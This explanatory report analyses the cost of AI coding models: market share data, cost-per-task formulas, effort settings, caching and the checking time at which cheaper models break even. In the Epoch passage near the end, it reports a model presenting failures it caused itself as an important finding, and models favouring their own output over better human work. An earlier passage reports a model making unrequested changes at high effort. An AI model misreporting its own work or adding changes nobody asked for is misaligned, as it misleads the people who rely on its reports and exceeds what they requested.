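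Some closed models are also cheap, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which was sixth in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week to 7 December. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 led with 77.8 trillion tokens, and Opus 5.5 came fourth with 9.82 trillion. At the average prices Zhang gives, that usage would cost about $1.6 million for DeepSeek's model and $5.8 million for Opus. Neither Fable nor Astra was in the top ten.

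Zhang reports that Anthropic's share of programming spending on OpenRouter also fell, from 76 per cent in January to 39 per cent in November. Three Chinese developers of open-weight models, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, together took 34 per cent in November, up from 4 per cent a year earlier. This is the strongest evidence in any of the records that programmers are paying for cheaper models instead of expensive ones, because it covers only coding and measures spending. Even so, if coding spending grew as fast as spending on the whole platform, Anthropic's coding revenue there roughly quadrupled.

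Top-tier models have also gained share at times. According to Zhang, GPT-6 Astra brought OpenAI almost level with Anthropic in September, at 39 per cent to 40 among the four biggest closed labs. Anthropic's share then rose back to 52 per cent with Opus 5.5, which costs half as much as Astra does now.

OpenRouter's data probably exaggerate the move to cheap models, because the marketplace is most useful to people who compare models and prices. Someone who wants only Claude can buy it from Anthropic or use it through a Claude subscription, and neither purchase appears in the data. OpenRouter is also small, and acknowledges that it "isn't the whole market". At the late-November average of $0.14 per million paid tokens, 250 trillion tokens a week would cost customers at most $35 million, or $1.8 billion a year, compared with Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion in July.

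### Vercel's gateway shows the same split

Vercel's traffic, mostly from software teams, is a better guide to business demand than OpenRouter's, and it moved in the same direction. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that open-weight models rose from 11 per cent of tokens in April to 29 per cent in June, while accounting for under 4 per cent of spending. In August they handled a majority of tokens for the first time, and *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) puts their share that month at 56 per cent of tokens and 14 per cent of estimated spending.

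| Record | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Price of a closed token relative to an open-weight one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, April | 11% | under 4% | 3 times or more |
| Vercel, June | 29% | under 4% | 10 times or more |
| Vercel, July | 36% | nearly 9% | about 6 times |
| Vercel, August | 56% | 14% | about 8 times |
| OpenRouter, late November | 78% | just over 25% | about 10 times |

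*The last column follows from the two shares beside it and is approximate.*

The number of tokens processed by closed models may have fallen at Vercel, though it did not at OpenRouter. Closed models' share at Vercel fell from 64 to 44 per cent between July and August, so total volume would have had to grow by 45 per cent to keep that number from falling. Total volume grew by 29 per cent in June.

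Much of this was one cheap model replacing another. Vercel found that July's change was concentrated in consumer-facing work such as personal assistants, where Google's token share fell by more than half in a month and most of the lost share went to DeepSeek. This shift has little bearing on whether programmers gave up Opus or Fable.

Most large customers had not moved either. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that in June about one in eight enterprise customers on Vercel's gateway ran any open-weight model in production. Vercel's data leave out subscriptions and direct purchases from the labs, and companies without their own software teams have little reason to use the gateway.

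### How Kharazian's reading changed

In August, Kharazian saw Fable's weak sales and the rising use of cheaper models as a threat to the labs, and the September index added evidence for that view. By November, Kharazian called frontier models' higher share of spending an "area of reprieve", but still expected cheaper models to gain from work outside engineering. A December list of myths included the idea that firms were cutting their spending by switching to lightweight models. Kharazian now attributed the declines to price cuts on both frontier and lightweight models.

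The August and December readings differ partly because the first was largely about Fable, while the second covers a whole class of models. Businesses can refuse Fable and still move from Sonnet to Opus as they gain experience. The readings do conflict over why spending slowed, and the data mostly support the later one. If a frontier token costs two and a half times as much as a non-frontier token, a fall in the frontier share from 53 to 45 per cent of tokens lowers the average price by about 7 per cent. The effective price in Ramp's data fell 41 per cent between its March peak and September, to $0.68, so switching between classes can explain only a small part of the drop. In October the average price fell another 21 per cent while the frontier class gained spend share, which is hard to reconcile with a wide move to cheaper models.

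The earlier reading fits Vercel's data better. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that the average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell 23.2 per cent in August. At July's relative prices, the rise in open-weight models' share of tokens from 36 to 56 per cent would by itself have lowered the average price by about 24 per cent.

OpenRouter's results lie between the two readings and add a cause that neither mentions, greater use of cached text. 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, breaks down the 84 per cent fall in OpenRouter's average price during 2026. Rereading more text from the cache accounts for 33 points, the move to open-weight models for 28, and a larger share of input tokens for 16. New models that launched at lower prices account for only about 3. Some of the effect that Kharazian attributes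 to price cuts in Ramp's data may also come from longer sessions and better caching.

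## What does one coding task cost on an expensive model and on a cheap one?

What a developer pays to have one bug fixed depends on the model's prices and on how much text the model reads and writes before it finishes, so average prices across a market are a poor guide. Two models with the same input and output prices have differed more than twofold in cost on the same test, and some models have cost more per task than rivals with higher list prices.

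### The formula and a worked session

Cost per task is the total model charge for one attempt at one piece of work:

*cost per task = fresh input × input price + cache reads × cache-read price + output × output price*

Fresh input is text that the model has not processed before. Prices are per million tokens, so token counts are entered in millions. The formula covers one attempt and leaves out the surcharge for writing fresh input to the cache, any failed attempts, and the time a developer spends checking the result.

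Suppose a session has 2 million input tokens, 90 per cent of them cache reads, and 20,000 output tokens. At Fable 5's prices in June 2026, the 200,000 fresh tokens cost $2.00, the 1.8 million cache reads $1.80 and the output $1.00, for a total of $4.80. At Fable 5.2's prices the same session costs $2.76. The table shows what it costs on other models at their current list prices.

| Model | Fresh input | Cache reads | Output | Total |
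|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | $2.00 | $1.80 | $1.00 | $4.80 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $1.60 | $0.72 | $0.80 | $3.12 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $1.60 | $0.36 | $0.80 | $2.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.80 | $0.36 | $0.40 | $1.56 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.40 | $0.18 | $0.20 | $0.78 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (Doubleword) | $0.26 | $0.23 | $0.08 | $0.58 |

*No cache-write charges. Totals may differ slightly from the sum of the parts because of rounding.*

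These proportions are realistic. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* records 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens for one full benchmark run. Output was therefore just under 1 per cent of input, as in the worked session.

Cache reads account for $1.44 of the $2.04 that Fable buyers save on this session compared with June. They also narrow the cost gap between expensive and cheap models. Fable 5.2's output costs ten times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro's and its fresh input six times as much, but the session costs only 4.8 times as much because cache reads cost 20 cents per million tokens on Fable and 13 cents on V4 Pro.

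Some cheap models come with a much smaller discount on reread text. In June, Cursor's own model, Composer, cost 50 cents per million input tokens, a twentieth of Fable's price. But its cache reads cost 40 per cent of the input price, according to Pike's *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* (2026), which makes them 20 cents, the same as Fable 5.2's current price. If a host gives no discount on GLM 5.3 Flash, the worked session costs 41 cents at LLMBase's prices. That is not far below the cost on V4 Pro, even though V4 Pro's fresh input costs more than six times as much.

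The cost depends heavily on how much of the input is cached. On Fable 5.2 the session costs $1.51 if 98 per cent of the input is cached and $9.00 if only half is. A harness that changes text near the start of the conversation, or leaves a session idle until the cache expires, can therefore raise the cost by more than the difference between Fable and Opus.

### Why the same price per token gives different bills

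The worked session assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, but in practice the number varies. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both cost $10 for input and $50 for output. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives them equal scores on its Intelligence Index, a composite of tests in office work, coding, science and general knowledge. At their highest effort settings, Astra cost $3.26 per task and wrote 27,000 output tokens, while Fable cost $7.63 and wrote 78,000. Fable cost more even though its cache reads were a quarter of the price of Astra's.

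Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, got a similar result on FrontierCode, its test of whether a project's maintainer would accept a model's changes. According to Cognition's *GPT-6 Astra is now available in Devin* (2026), Astra scored within 0.4 points of Fable 5 and cost 64 per cent less. The two models had the same prices for fresh input, cache reads and output, so the saving came from the number and mix of tokens each used.

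The cost of a task also depends on the number of turns. A turn is one request to the model and its reply. The model rereads the whole conversation on every turn, so the total amount of rereading grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. On one set of office tasks, Artificial Analysis counted 24 turns per task for Astra, 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

The earlier hypothetical 40-request session started at 20,000 tokens and grew by 2,500 with each turn. A model that finished the same job in 24 turns would reread 1.1 million tokens, while one that needed 60 turns would reread 5.5 million. Including cache writes, the two sessions would have cost about $2.66 and $9.05 on Fable 5 in June, compared with $1.47 and $3.97 at Fable 5.2's prices. Cheaper cache reads have made long sessions less expensive, but they still cost more than short ones.

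Taking fewer turns may lower the quality of the work. Astra scored about 45 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on those office tasks, on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, possibly because it stopped when it could still have improved its work.

### When the model with the lower price costs more

Claude Sonnet 5 is the best-known case of a model with lower token prices costing more per task. Anthropic launched it at the end of June at $3 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis found that Sonnet cost $2.29 per task, about 15 per cent more than Opus, because it went through more rounds of reasoning. If Sonnet's other prices were also three fifths of Opus's, it must have used nearly twice as many tokens. Sonnet cost more than Opus at high effort but less at low and medium effort.

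In two comparisons, Opus 5 cost more per task than a model with double its list price. Cognition's *Fable 5.1 in Devin and Why It's Cheaper than Opus 5* (2026) reports that, at medium effort, Fable 5.1 cost $2.68 per FrontierCode task and Opus 5 cost $3.51. In Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, GPT-6 Astra cost $7.09 per task at maximum effort and scored 62, while Opus 5 cost about $10 and scored 60.

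| Test and effort setting | Model with the higher list price | Model with the lower list price |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | Opus 4.8, about $2.00 | Sonnet 5, $2.29 |
| Cognition, FrontierCode 1.1, medium | Fable 5.1, $2.68 | Opus 5, $3.51 |
| Artificial Analysis, coding agents, max | GPT-6 Astra, $7.09 | Opus 5, about $10 |
| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index, 1 September, max | Fable 5.1, $3.76 | Opus 5, $2.34 |
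| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index, late September, max | GPT-6 Astra, $3.26 | GPT-6.1 Sol, $0.72 |

*Cost per task. The tests use different tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.*

In each of the three reversals, the more expensive model's list price was at most twice the other's, so the cheaper model could cancel the difference by using twice as many tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol's prices were a fifth of Astra's, and its cost per task was 22 per cent of Astra's, so almost the whole price difference carried over to the cost per task. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) put Sol one point behind Astra on the Intelligence Index and two points behind on the coding index.

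A small coding task costs only a few cents on a very cheap model. The developers of Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for building websites, test models on 21 small tasks in a web application, with three attempts at each and hidden checks on the results. Ruby on Rails (2026) reports that GLM 5.3 Flash succeeded in 52 of its 63 attempts, which cost $3.31 in total, or about five cents each. Grok 4.6 had the same success rate at fifteen times the cost, or nearly 80 cents an attempt. At five cents each, a developer could run ten attempts an hour for an eight-hour day and spend $4.

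### Did Fable 5.1 make tasks cheaper?

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the end of August with the same input and output prices as Fable 5, but cut the price of cache reads by 75 per cent. Within a day, Cognition reported that the cost of a task had fallen by 54 per cent, while Artificial Analysis reported that it had risen by 20 per cent.

Cognition reported that the cost per task on FrontierCode at medium effort fell from $5.84 to $2.68 with Fable 5.1. A typical task on Fable 5.1 used about 3 million cache-read tokens, 70,000 uncached input tokens and 21,000 output tokens, which would have cost $4.99 at the old cache-read price. So $2.31 of the $3.16 saving came from the price cut, and the remaining 85 cents came from differences in how Fable 5.1 used tokens.

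Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its Intelligence Index at maximum effort and found that Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task, up from $3.14 for Fable 5. Cheaper cache reads saved about $1.40 per task, which implies nearly 1.9 million cache reads, close to the 1.8 million in the worked session. But Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5, and at $50 per million, the extra tokens cost more than the cheaper cache reads saved.

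Both measurements are credible, and the effort setting probably explains most of the difference. In Artificial Analysis's results, Fable 5.1 cost more per task than Fable 5 when both ran at the highest setting. At its second-highest setting, Fable 5.1 cost $2.72 per task, less than Fable 5 at its highest, and scored 65 to Fable 5's 62. The type of work also matters. Artificial Analysis found that the savings were concentrated in agent tasks, and FrontierCode consists entirely of programming, where the agent keeps rereading the same files.

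Cognition sells Fable through Devin and had updated its harness to make better use of the cheap cache reads. Its result is a fair guide for programmers whose harness caches well, but too optimistic for others.

Cognition's comparison with Opus 5 is more out of date. Opus used 4.5 million cache-read tokens, about 50% more than Fable, at 50 cents per million, twice Fable's price. Anthropic has since given Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 the same cache-read price. With Cognition's token counts and December's prices, the task would cost about $2.14 on Fable and $1.88 on Opus. The newer models surely use different numbers of tokens, but Fable no longer has the lower cache-read price that made it cheaper than Opus.

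### The newest top-tier models

The headline of *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) announces a 20 per cent "API cost reduction". Fable's price per token fell by that much in November, but its cost per task on the Intelligence Index roughly doubled. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.2 at maximum effort cost $26.54 per task, the highest of the 73 models in the comparison, and ran for 44 minutes.

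On the same version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* puts that model's cost at $10.85 per task at the second-highest effort setting, and its range of prices implies about $13 at the most expensive setting. The extra spending raised the score from 50 to 65.

GPT-6 Astra cost $6.24 per task on this version and scored 57. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scores five points higher, three behind Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). OpenAI cut the price of input and output by 20 per cent and of cached input by 60 per cent, so a task that used the same tokens would cost between $2.50 and $5.00, depending on how much of the bill is cache reads. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that both new models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, so the true cost may be at the lower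 end.

GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both score 57, but Sol costs roughly 94 cents per task, about 15 per cent of what Astra costs. Fable 5.2 at maximum effort scores eight points higher than Sol and costs 28 times as much per task, although its list price is only four times as high.

$26.54 is a poor estimate of the price of fixing a bug, because coding had only a quarter of the weight in this version of the index when Artificial Analysis introduced it in October. The rest covers knowledge work, science and general questions, and the knowledge work includes simulated projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. On Artificial Analysis's coding index, GPT-6.2 Astra scored no better than GPT-6 Astra, and Sol lost three points.

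Costs from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index can't be compared. Fable 5.1 at maximum effort cost $3.76 per task on 1 September and $7.63 on 9 September, although its prices were the same on both dates. Artificial Analysis had published a revised index on 4 September, and under the version after that, the figure rose to about $13. A chart of these three figures would show changes in the difficulty of the test.

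### What effort settings do to a bill

A higher effort setting lengthens a model's reasoning and usually makes it take more actions, each of which adds more rereading. On CursorBench 3.1, Cursor's own coding test, Fable 5 took 47 steps per task at medium effort and 76 at maximum. The cost per task rose from $8.27 to $18.02 and the score from 69.8 to 72.9 per cent, so each additional percentage point cost more than $3 per task on average.

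Cursor's default effort setting for Fable 5 was high, one level above medium. At that setting, the model cost $10.81 and scored 70.6 per cent. Opus 4.7 is a cheaper model, but at maximum effort it cost $11.02, took 96 steps and scored only 64.8 per cent. In that comparison, a developer would have done better using the more expensive model at lower effort.

Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at all five of its settings. Output tokens are for the whole test.

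| Effort | Score | Output tokens | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
| Medium (default) | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

Moving from the low setting to medium adds nine points and uses less than twice as many tokens. Moving from medium to max adds another five points but triples the output and the waiting time. On September's version of the test, a task cost $0.82 at the lowest setting and $3.26 at the highest.

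For ordinary programming, more effort can make the result worse. Cognition found that Fable 5.1's FrontierCode score peaked at medium effort. At higher settings the model passed more of the tests, but it also made more unrequested changes, such as adding an extra comment or automated check. These changes lower the score because a maintainer would have to review or remove them.

A 2026 review in the French trade publication LeMagIT, *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher*, concludes that Fable 5.2 is worth choosing only at high effort and is less effective at the medium and low settings. People who buy a top-tier model for its lead over cheaper ones may lose most of that lead when they lower the effort to save money.

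At the lowest setting, Anthropic's models also cost what you would expect from their list prices. On September's index, a low-effort task cost $2.37 on Fable 5.1 and $1.10 on Opus 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*. Artificial Analysis lists the same task at 51 cents on Sonnet 5. The reversals seem to come mostly from cheaper models doing much more reasoning and work when the setting allows it. They can also occur between open-weight and closed models. On the same index, GLM-5.2 at maximum effort cost 96 cents, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2*, which is more than GPT-6 Astra cost at low effort.

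Published costs often come from the highest effort setting, because companies and testers want each model's best score. A developer who leaves GPT-6 Astra at its default setting pays far less than the published $6.24. So a comparison of two models at maximum effort may show costs that few programmers pay.

### Long conversations and subagents

Rereading also makes long tool outputs expensive. Suppose a coding agent runs a test suite at the fifth turn of a 40-turn session and the harness adds a 10,000-token log to the context. On Fable 5.2, writing the log to the cache costs 10 cents and rereading it 35 times costs 7 cents. In June, on Fable 5, the same log would have cost about 48 cents, mostly for rereading, and ten such logs in a session would have cost nearly $5.

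Pike describes a startup whose coding agents ran up a bill of $10,000 a week, enough to hire a good engineer. One cause was that the agents ran tests with detailed output when they needed only the word "success". Agents running in the cloud uploaded unfinished work about ten times as often as sessions led by a person, and each upload set off automated checks, some of them run by language models. Cursor also added a markup to the model makers' prices. The startup cut its spending sharply within a couple of days while keeping most of its speed and still using expensive models.

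A subagent is a separate session that the main agent starts for one part of the job. It has its own, shorter conversation, so it doesn't reread what the others have done. In the earlier example, one 60-turn session would have cost $9.05 on Fable 5 in June, while three 20-turn sessions would have cost $6.45, even though each has to read its own 20,000 tokens of instructions and files. At Fable 5.2's prices, the single session costs $3.97 and the three shorter ones cost $3.71. The cost of having the main agent write the subagents' instructions and read their reports can easily cancel that saving. Cheap cache reads have removed much of the financial reason for splitting up a job, though subagents can still finish sooner by working at the same time.

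Subagents become expensive when the main agent starts a lot of them. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand. A 20-turn subagent costs about $1.24 if it also runs on Fable, so a thousand of them cost about $1,240, and many may read the same files. On Sonnet 5.5, each would cost 35 cents if it used the same tokens. Cognition sells a version of this arrangement, in which a frontier model plans and reviews while cheaper models do the work. Cognition's system scored 63.2 on FrontierCode for $1.43 a task, compared with 63.6 for $2.68 when Fable 5.1 did everything.

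## When is a cheaper model good enough?

Cost per task covers a single attempt, and some attempts fail. The developer then pays for another run and has already spent time reading code that nobody will keep. Cost per accepted change includes both, counting model charges and human checking time over all attempts until a change is good enough to keep:

*cost per accepted change = (run cost + checking cost) ÷ acceptance rate*

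The acceptance rate is the chance that one attempt is good enough. At 65 per cent, a developer needs an average of 1 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.54, attempts per change, and pays for a run and a check each time.

### Two invented cases

Suppose a run costs $3.00 on an expensive model and $0.30 on a cheap one, and a developer's time costs $100 an hour. On harder work, the developer accepts 85 per cent of the expensive model's attempts and 65 per cent of the cheap one's. On routine work, the rates are 95 and 90 per cent.

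| Checking time per attempt | Harder work, expensive | Harder work, cheap | Routine work, expensive | Routine work, cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.53 | $0.46 | $3.16 | $0.33 |
| 2 minutes | $7.45 | $5.59 | $6.67 | $4.04 |
| 15 minutes | $32.94 | $38.92 | $29.47 | $28.11 |
| 45 minutes | $91.76 | $115.85 | $82.11 | $83.67 |

*Cost per accepted change, with checking time at $100 an hour.*

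The cheap model always saves money on runs, but it needs more attempts, and each one takes time to check. The models tie when the checking cost is

*(p × R − P × r) ÷ (P − p)*

where *P* and *R* are the expensive model's acceptance rate and run cost, and *p* and *r* are the cheap model's. For the harder work this gives (0.65 × 3.00 − 0.85 × 0.30) ÷ 0.20, or about $8.50, which is five minutes of the developer's time. For the routine work it gives about $48, or 29 minutes. Few people spend half an hour checking a routine fix, so the cheap model usually wins there.

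Switching to a cheaper model also reduces the total cost by much less than it reduces the model bill, because each attempt still has to be checked. Suppose a team needs 100 accepted changes, 80 routine and 20 harder, and spends ten minutes checking each attempt. Using the cheap model instead of the expensive one for everything cuts the model bill from $323 to $36, or 89 per cent. But the total cost, including checking, falls only from $2,119 to $2,030, or about 4 per cent.

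### When failures repeat or go unnoticed

The formula assumes that a retry after a failure is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, and that the developer notices every failure. Neither assumption is quite true, and both make the cheaper model look better than it is.

A model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. Suppose that in the harder work above, both models succeed 95 per cent of the time on 60 tasks in 100, while on the other 40 the expensive model succeeds 70 per cent of the time and the cheap one 20 per cent. The averages are still 85 and 65 per cent, but the cheap model now needs an average of five attempts at each of the 40 difficult tasks. Overall, it needs 2.63 attempts per change instead of 1.54, and the checking cost at which the models tie falls from $8.50 to about $2, or just over a minute of checking.

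Even a top-tier model's failures cluster in this way. In the tests by Ruby on Rails, Fable 5.1 succeeded in 92 per cent of its 63 attempts, so it failed about five times. It passed 20 of the 21 tasks at least once in three tries, so three of those failures were on the same task. If failures were independent, the model would fail any task all three times in only about one in a hundred such tests.

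Switching to a different cheap model may not help much. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports that when two models from different labs failed the same task, they shared at least one identical error 71 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 30 per cent. The tasks tested how well agents follow company policies, so coding errors may overlap less.

Most developers would give up on the cheap model long before the fifth attempt, but they can't always tell in advance which tasks to keep from it. Pike compares this to choosing easy jobs for a junior programmer and finding that one is extremely difficult. With luck, the cheap model stops quickly. Otherwise it spends a long time writing confident but incorrect changes that waste the developer's time or reach users.

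The cost of faults that reach users can determine which model is cheaper overall. In the routine case, suppose each attempt gets six minutes of checking, the reviewer misses one faulty change in five, and each missed fault later costs $500, or five hours of someone's time. The reviewer then misses two faults per hundred attempts with the cheap model and one with the expensive model. Leaving out the cost of missed faults, an accepted change costs $11.44 with the cheap model and $13.68 with the expensive one. Including it, the figures are $22.07 and $18.75. The expensive model costs less overall when a missed fault costs more than about $200.

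Many developers repair a flawed attempt by hand instead of running the model again. Each change then needs one run and one check with either model, so the choice depends on how long repairs take. The expensive model costs $2.70 more per run. On harder work, it avoids one repair in every five changes, so it pays for itself if a repair takes more than eight minutes, or $13.50 of the developer's time. On routine work, it avoids one repair in every twenty changes, so a repair would have to take more than 32 minutes.

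### What published tests imply

The website of Kotlin, a programming language used for many Android apps, lists the success rate and cost per task of 13 combinations of model and harness (Kotlin, 2026). The table covers six of them, all at high effort. Its last three columns apply the formula, counting each solved task as an accepted change.

| Model | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt | Per solved task, no checking | With 6 minutes' checking | With 30 minutes' checking |
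|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.3% | $0.84 | $1.12 | $14.40 | $67.52 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 73.7% | $2.64 | $3.58 | $17.15 | $71.42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.7% | $3.13 | $4.43 | $18.57 | $75.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 68.0% | $0.22 | $0.32 | $15.03 | $73.85 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.7% | $0.08 | $0.12 | $14.89 | $73.97 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 54.3% | $0.02 | $0.04 | $18.45 | $92.12 |

Without checking, DeepSeek's model costs a thirtieth as much per solved task as Fable 5.1. With about four minutes of checking, DeepSeek and Opus 5.5 cost the same, and with six minutes Opus is the cheapest, though only by about 50 cents. Luna's runs cost two cents each, but with six minutes of checking it costs more per solved task than Fable. Fable is never the cheapest per solved task, because Opus solved slightly more tasks at a third of the cost.

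Cursor's coding test last summer also suggests that a cheaper model can be good enough, since Opus 5 scored within half a point of Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* puts the cost per task at $17.32 for Fable and $8.23 for Opus, so Fable would be worth buying only if checking an attempt took more than 12 hours.

Newer cheap models also compete with older expensive ones. On version 4.0 of the test, Cursor lists Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort as scoring 39.2 per cent for $0.52 per task, and Opus 5 at low effort as scoring 40.7 per cent for $4.87. Counting the time spent checking, the two cost the same per solved task only when each attempt takes more than an hour to check.

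On the Rails tasks, the gap between the models was wider than the invented routine case assumes. Fable 5.1 cost $1.19 per attempt and succeeded 92 per cent of the time, while GLM 5.3 Flash cost about five cents and succeeded 83 per cent of the time. Fable is the better buy if checking an attempt takes more than six minutes, which is plausible for a small change. But Fable succeeded only six more times than GLM in 63 attempts each, and that difference could be due to chance.

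Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for coding and agents, on 1 December, and its comparison of Ergo with Opus 5.5 has almost the same acceptance rates as the invented harder case. According to Amazon (2026), Ergo solved 65.4 per cent of a private set of software tasks from Amazon's businesses, and Opus 5.5 solved 85.3 per cent. An Ergo attempt took 14 minutes and cost $1.41 on average. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports Amazon's claim that Ergo cost a tenth as much as Opus and was about 3.5 times as fast.

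Opus therefore cost about $14 per attempt and took about 50 minutes. The two models cost the same overall when checking costs about $40, or 24 minutes of a reviewer's time. The threshold was only five minutes in the invented case, but it rises in proportion to the cost of the runs, which is almost five times as high here. A change that took Opus 50 minutes to write also takes longer to check than a bug fix. If a reviewer needs half an hour, Opus costs less overall, even at ten times the price.

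Fable 5.2 solved 78.7 per cent of the same tasks, fewer than the cheaper Opus 5.5.

### Passing a test isn't the same as being accepted

The Kotlin, Rails and Amazon figures count a task as solved when the model's work passes the test, but the maintainer responsible for a project's code may still reject it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that had passed an automated coding benchmark. Agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote these changes and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to respond to feedback.

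If reviewers reject half of the passing changes from both models, each accepted change costs twice as much, but the checking cost at which the models break even stays the same because it depends on the ratio of the two acceptance rates. The break-even point falls if reviewers reject a larger share of the cheaper model's changes than of the other's. For example, if they accept 60 per cent of Opus 5.5's passing changes on the Kotlin tasks and 50 per cent of DeepSeek's, it falls from four minutes of checking to about 80 seconds.

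Amazon's results suggest that reviewers would reject more of the cheap model's work. Ergo solved 77 per cent as many tasks as Opus 5.5, but its code-quality score was only 65 per cent of Opus's. Fable 5.2 had the highest code-quality score, though it solved fewer tasks than Opus.

A pass rate can miss differences between two models that both finish a job. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents* (Bien), a software developer describes running the same podcast transcript through Ergo and Opus 5.5 to produce titles, links and a summary. Ergo cost between 21 and 35 cents and Opus $1.04. Both finished the job, but Opus asked whether to leave out a guest's personal topic, while Ergo included it without asking. Opus also followed the example format more closely and supplied 32 verified links to Ergo's 20. Only Ergo opened the pages it linked to, and it noticed that a startup's team was joining another company.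 This was one run of a job that involved no programming. Still, the price difference of about 70 to 80 cents is less than the cost of 30 seconds of a developer's time at $100 an hour, so avoiding one correction would cover it.

The work of expensive models needs checking too. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests of AI models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The researchers graded the models on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, using the standards Epoch sets for its staff. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for changes.

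Some of the mistakes would have been hard to spot. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about the models.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to doubt that a model can check its own work instead of a developer.

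Epoch's tasks are mostly research and design, so we can't infer much about bug fixes from the failure rate. Hong and colleagues note that models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. Epoch has also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### Why 77 per cent of the score isn't 77 per cent of the work

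The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) makes a popular argument for cheap models. In the week of 10 August, six models handled about 80 per cent of the tokens that OpenRouter's rankings credited to named models. Weighted by use, their average score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index was about 77 per cent of the best model's. They cost 50 cents per million tokens, which is 2.5 per cent of Fable 5's $20.

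The price comparison probably overstates the difference for coding because it ignores discounts for cached text. At Fable 5's list prices, a mix of three parts input to one part output costs $20, but Ramp's data implied that businesses paid closer to $2.20. Caching would also lower the price of the six cheap models, though some of them have smaller cache discounts.

The 77 per cent is harder to interpret, because a score is an average over the tasks chosen for the test. On a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, both models might pass the 70 easy ones, while the expensive model passes 20 of the other 30 and the cheap one passes 5. The cheap model would then score 75 to the other's 90, or 83 per cent as much. That figure would be wrong for a company whose work resembles the 70 easy tasks, where the models are equally good, and for one whose work resembles the other 30, where the cheap model is a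 quarter as good.

Cognition's FrontierCode shows how much a ratio can change when the tasks get harder. In *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the model solutions change 89 per cent more lines of code than in version 1.1, and maintainers set 43 per cent more conditions that a change must meet to score at all.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | Share of Opus 5.5's score | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share of Opus 5.5's score |
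|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 100% | 45.5% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 98% | 42.8% | 94% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 87% | 26.3% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 80% | 19.3% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 81% | 17.7% | 39% |

DeepSeek's model fell from 80 per cent of the leader's score to 42 per cent, though the model itself had not changed. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, also fell further behind. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) announced a score within a point of Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1, at 64 per cent less cost. On Terminal-Bench 4, a harder test of command-line work, SWE-2 scored 27.3 per cent and Fable scored 55.8 per cent.

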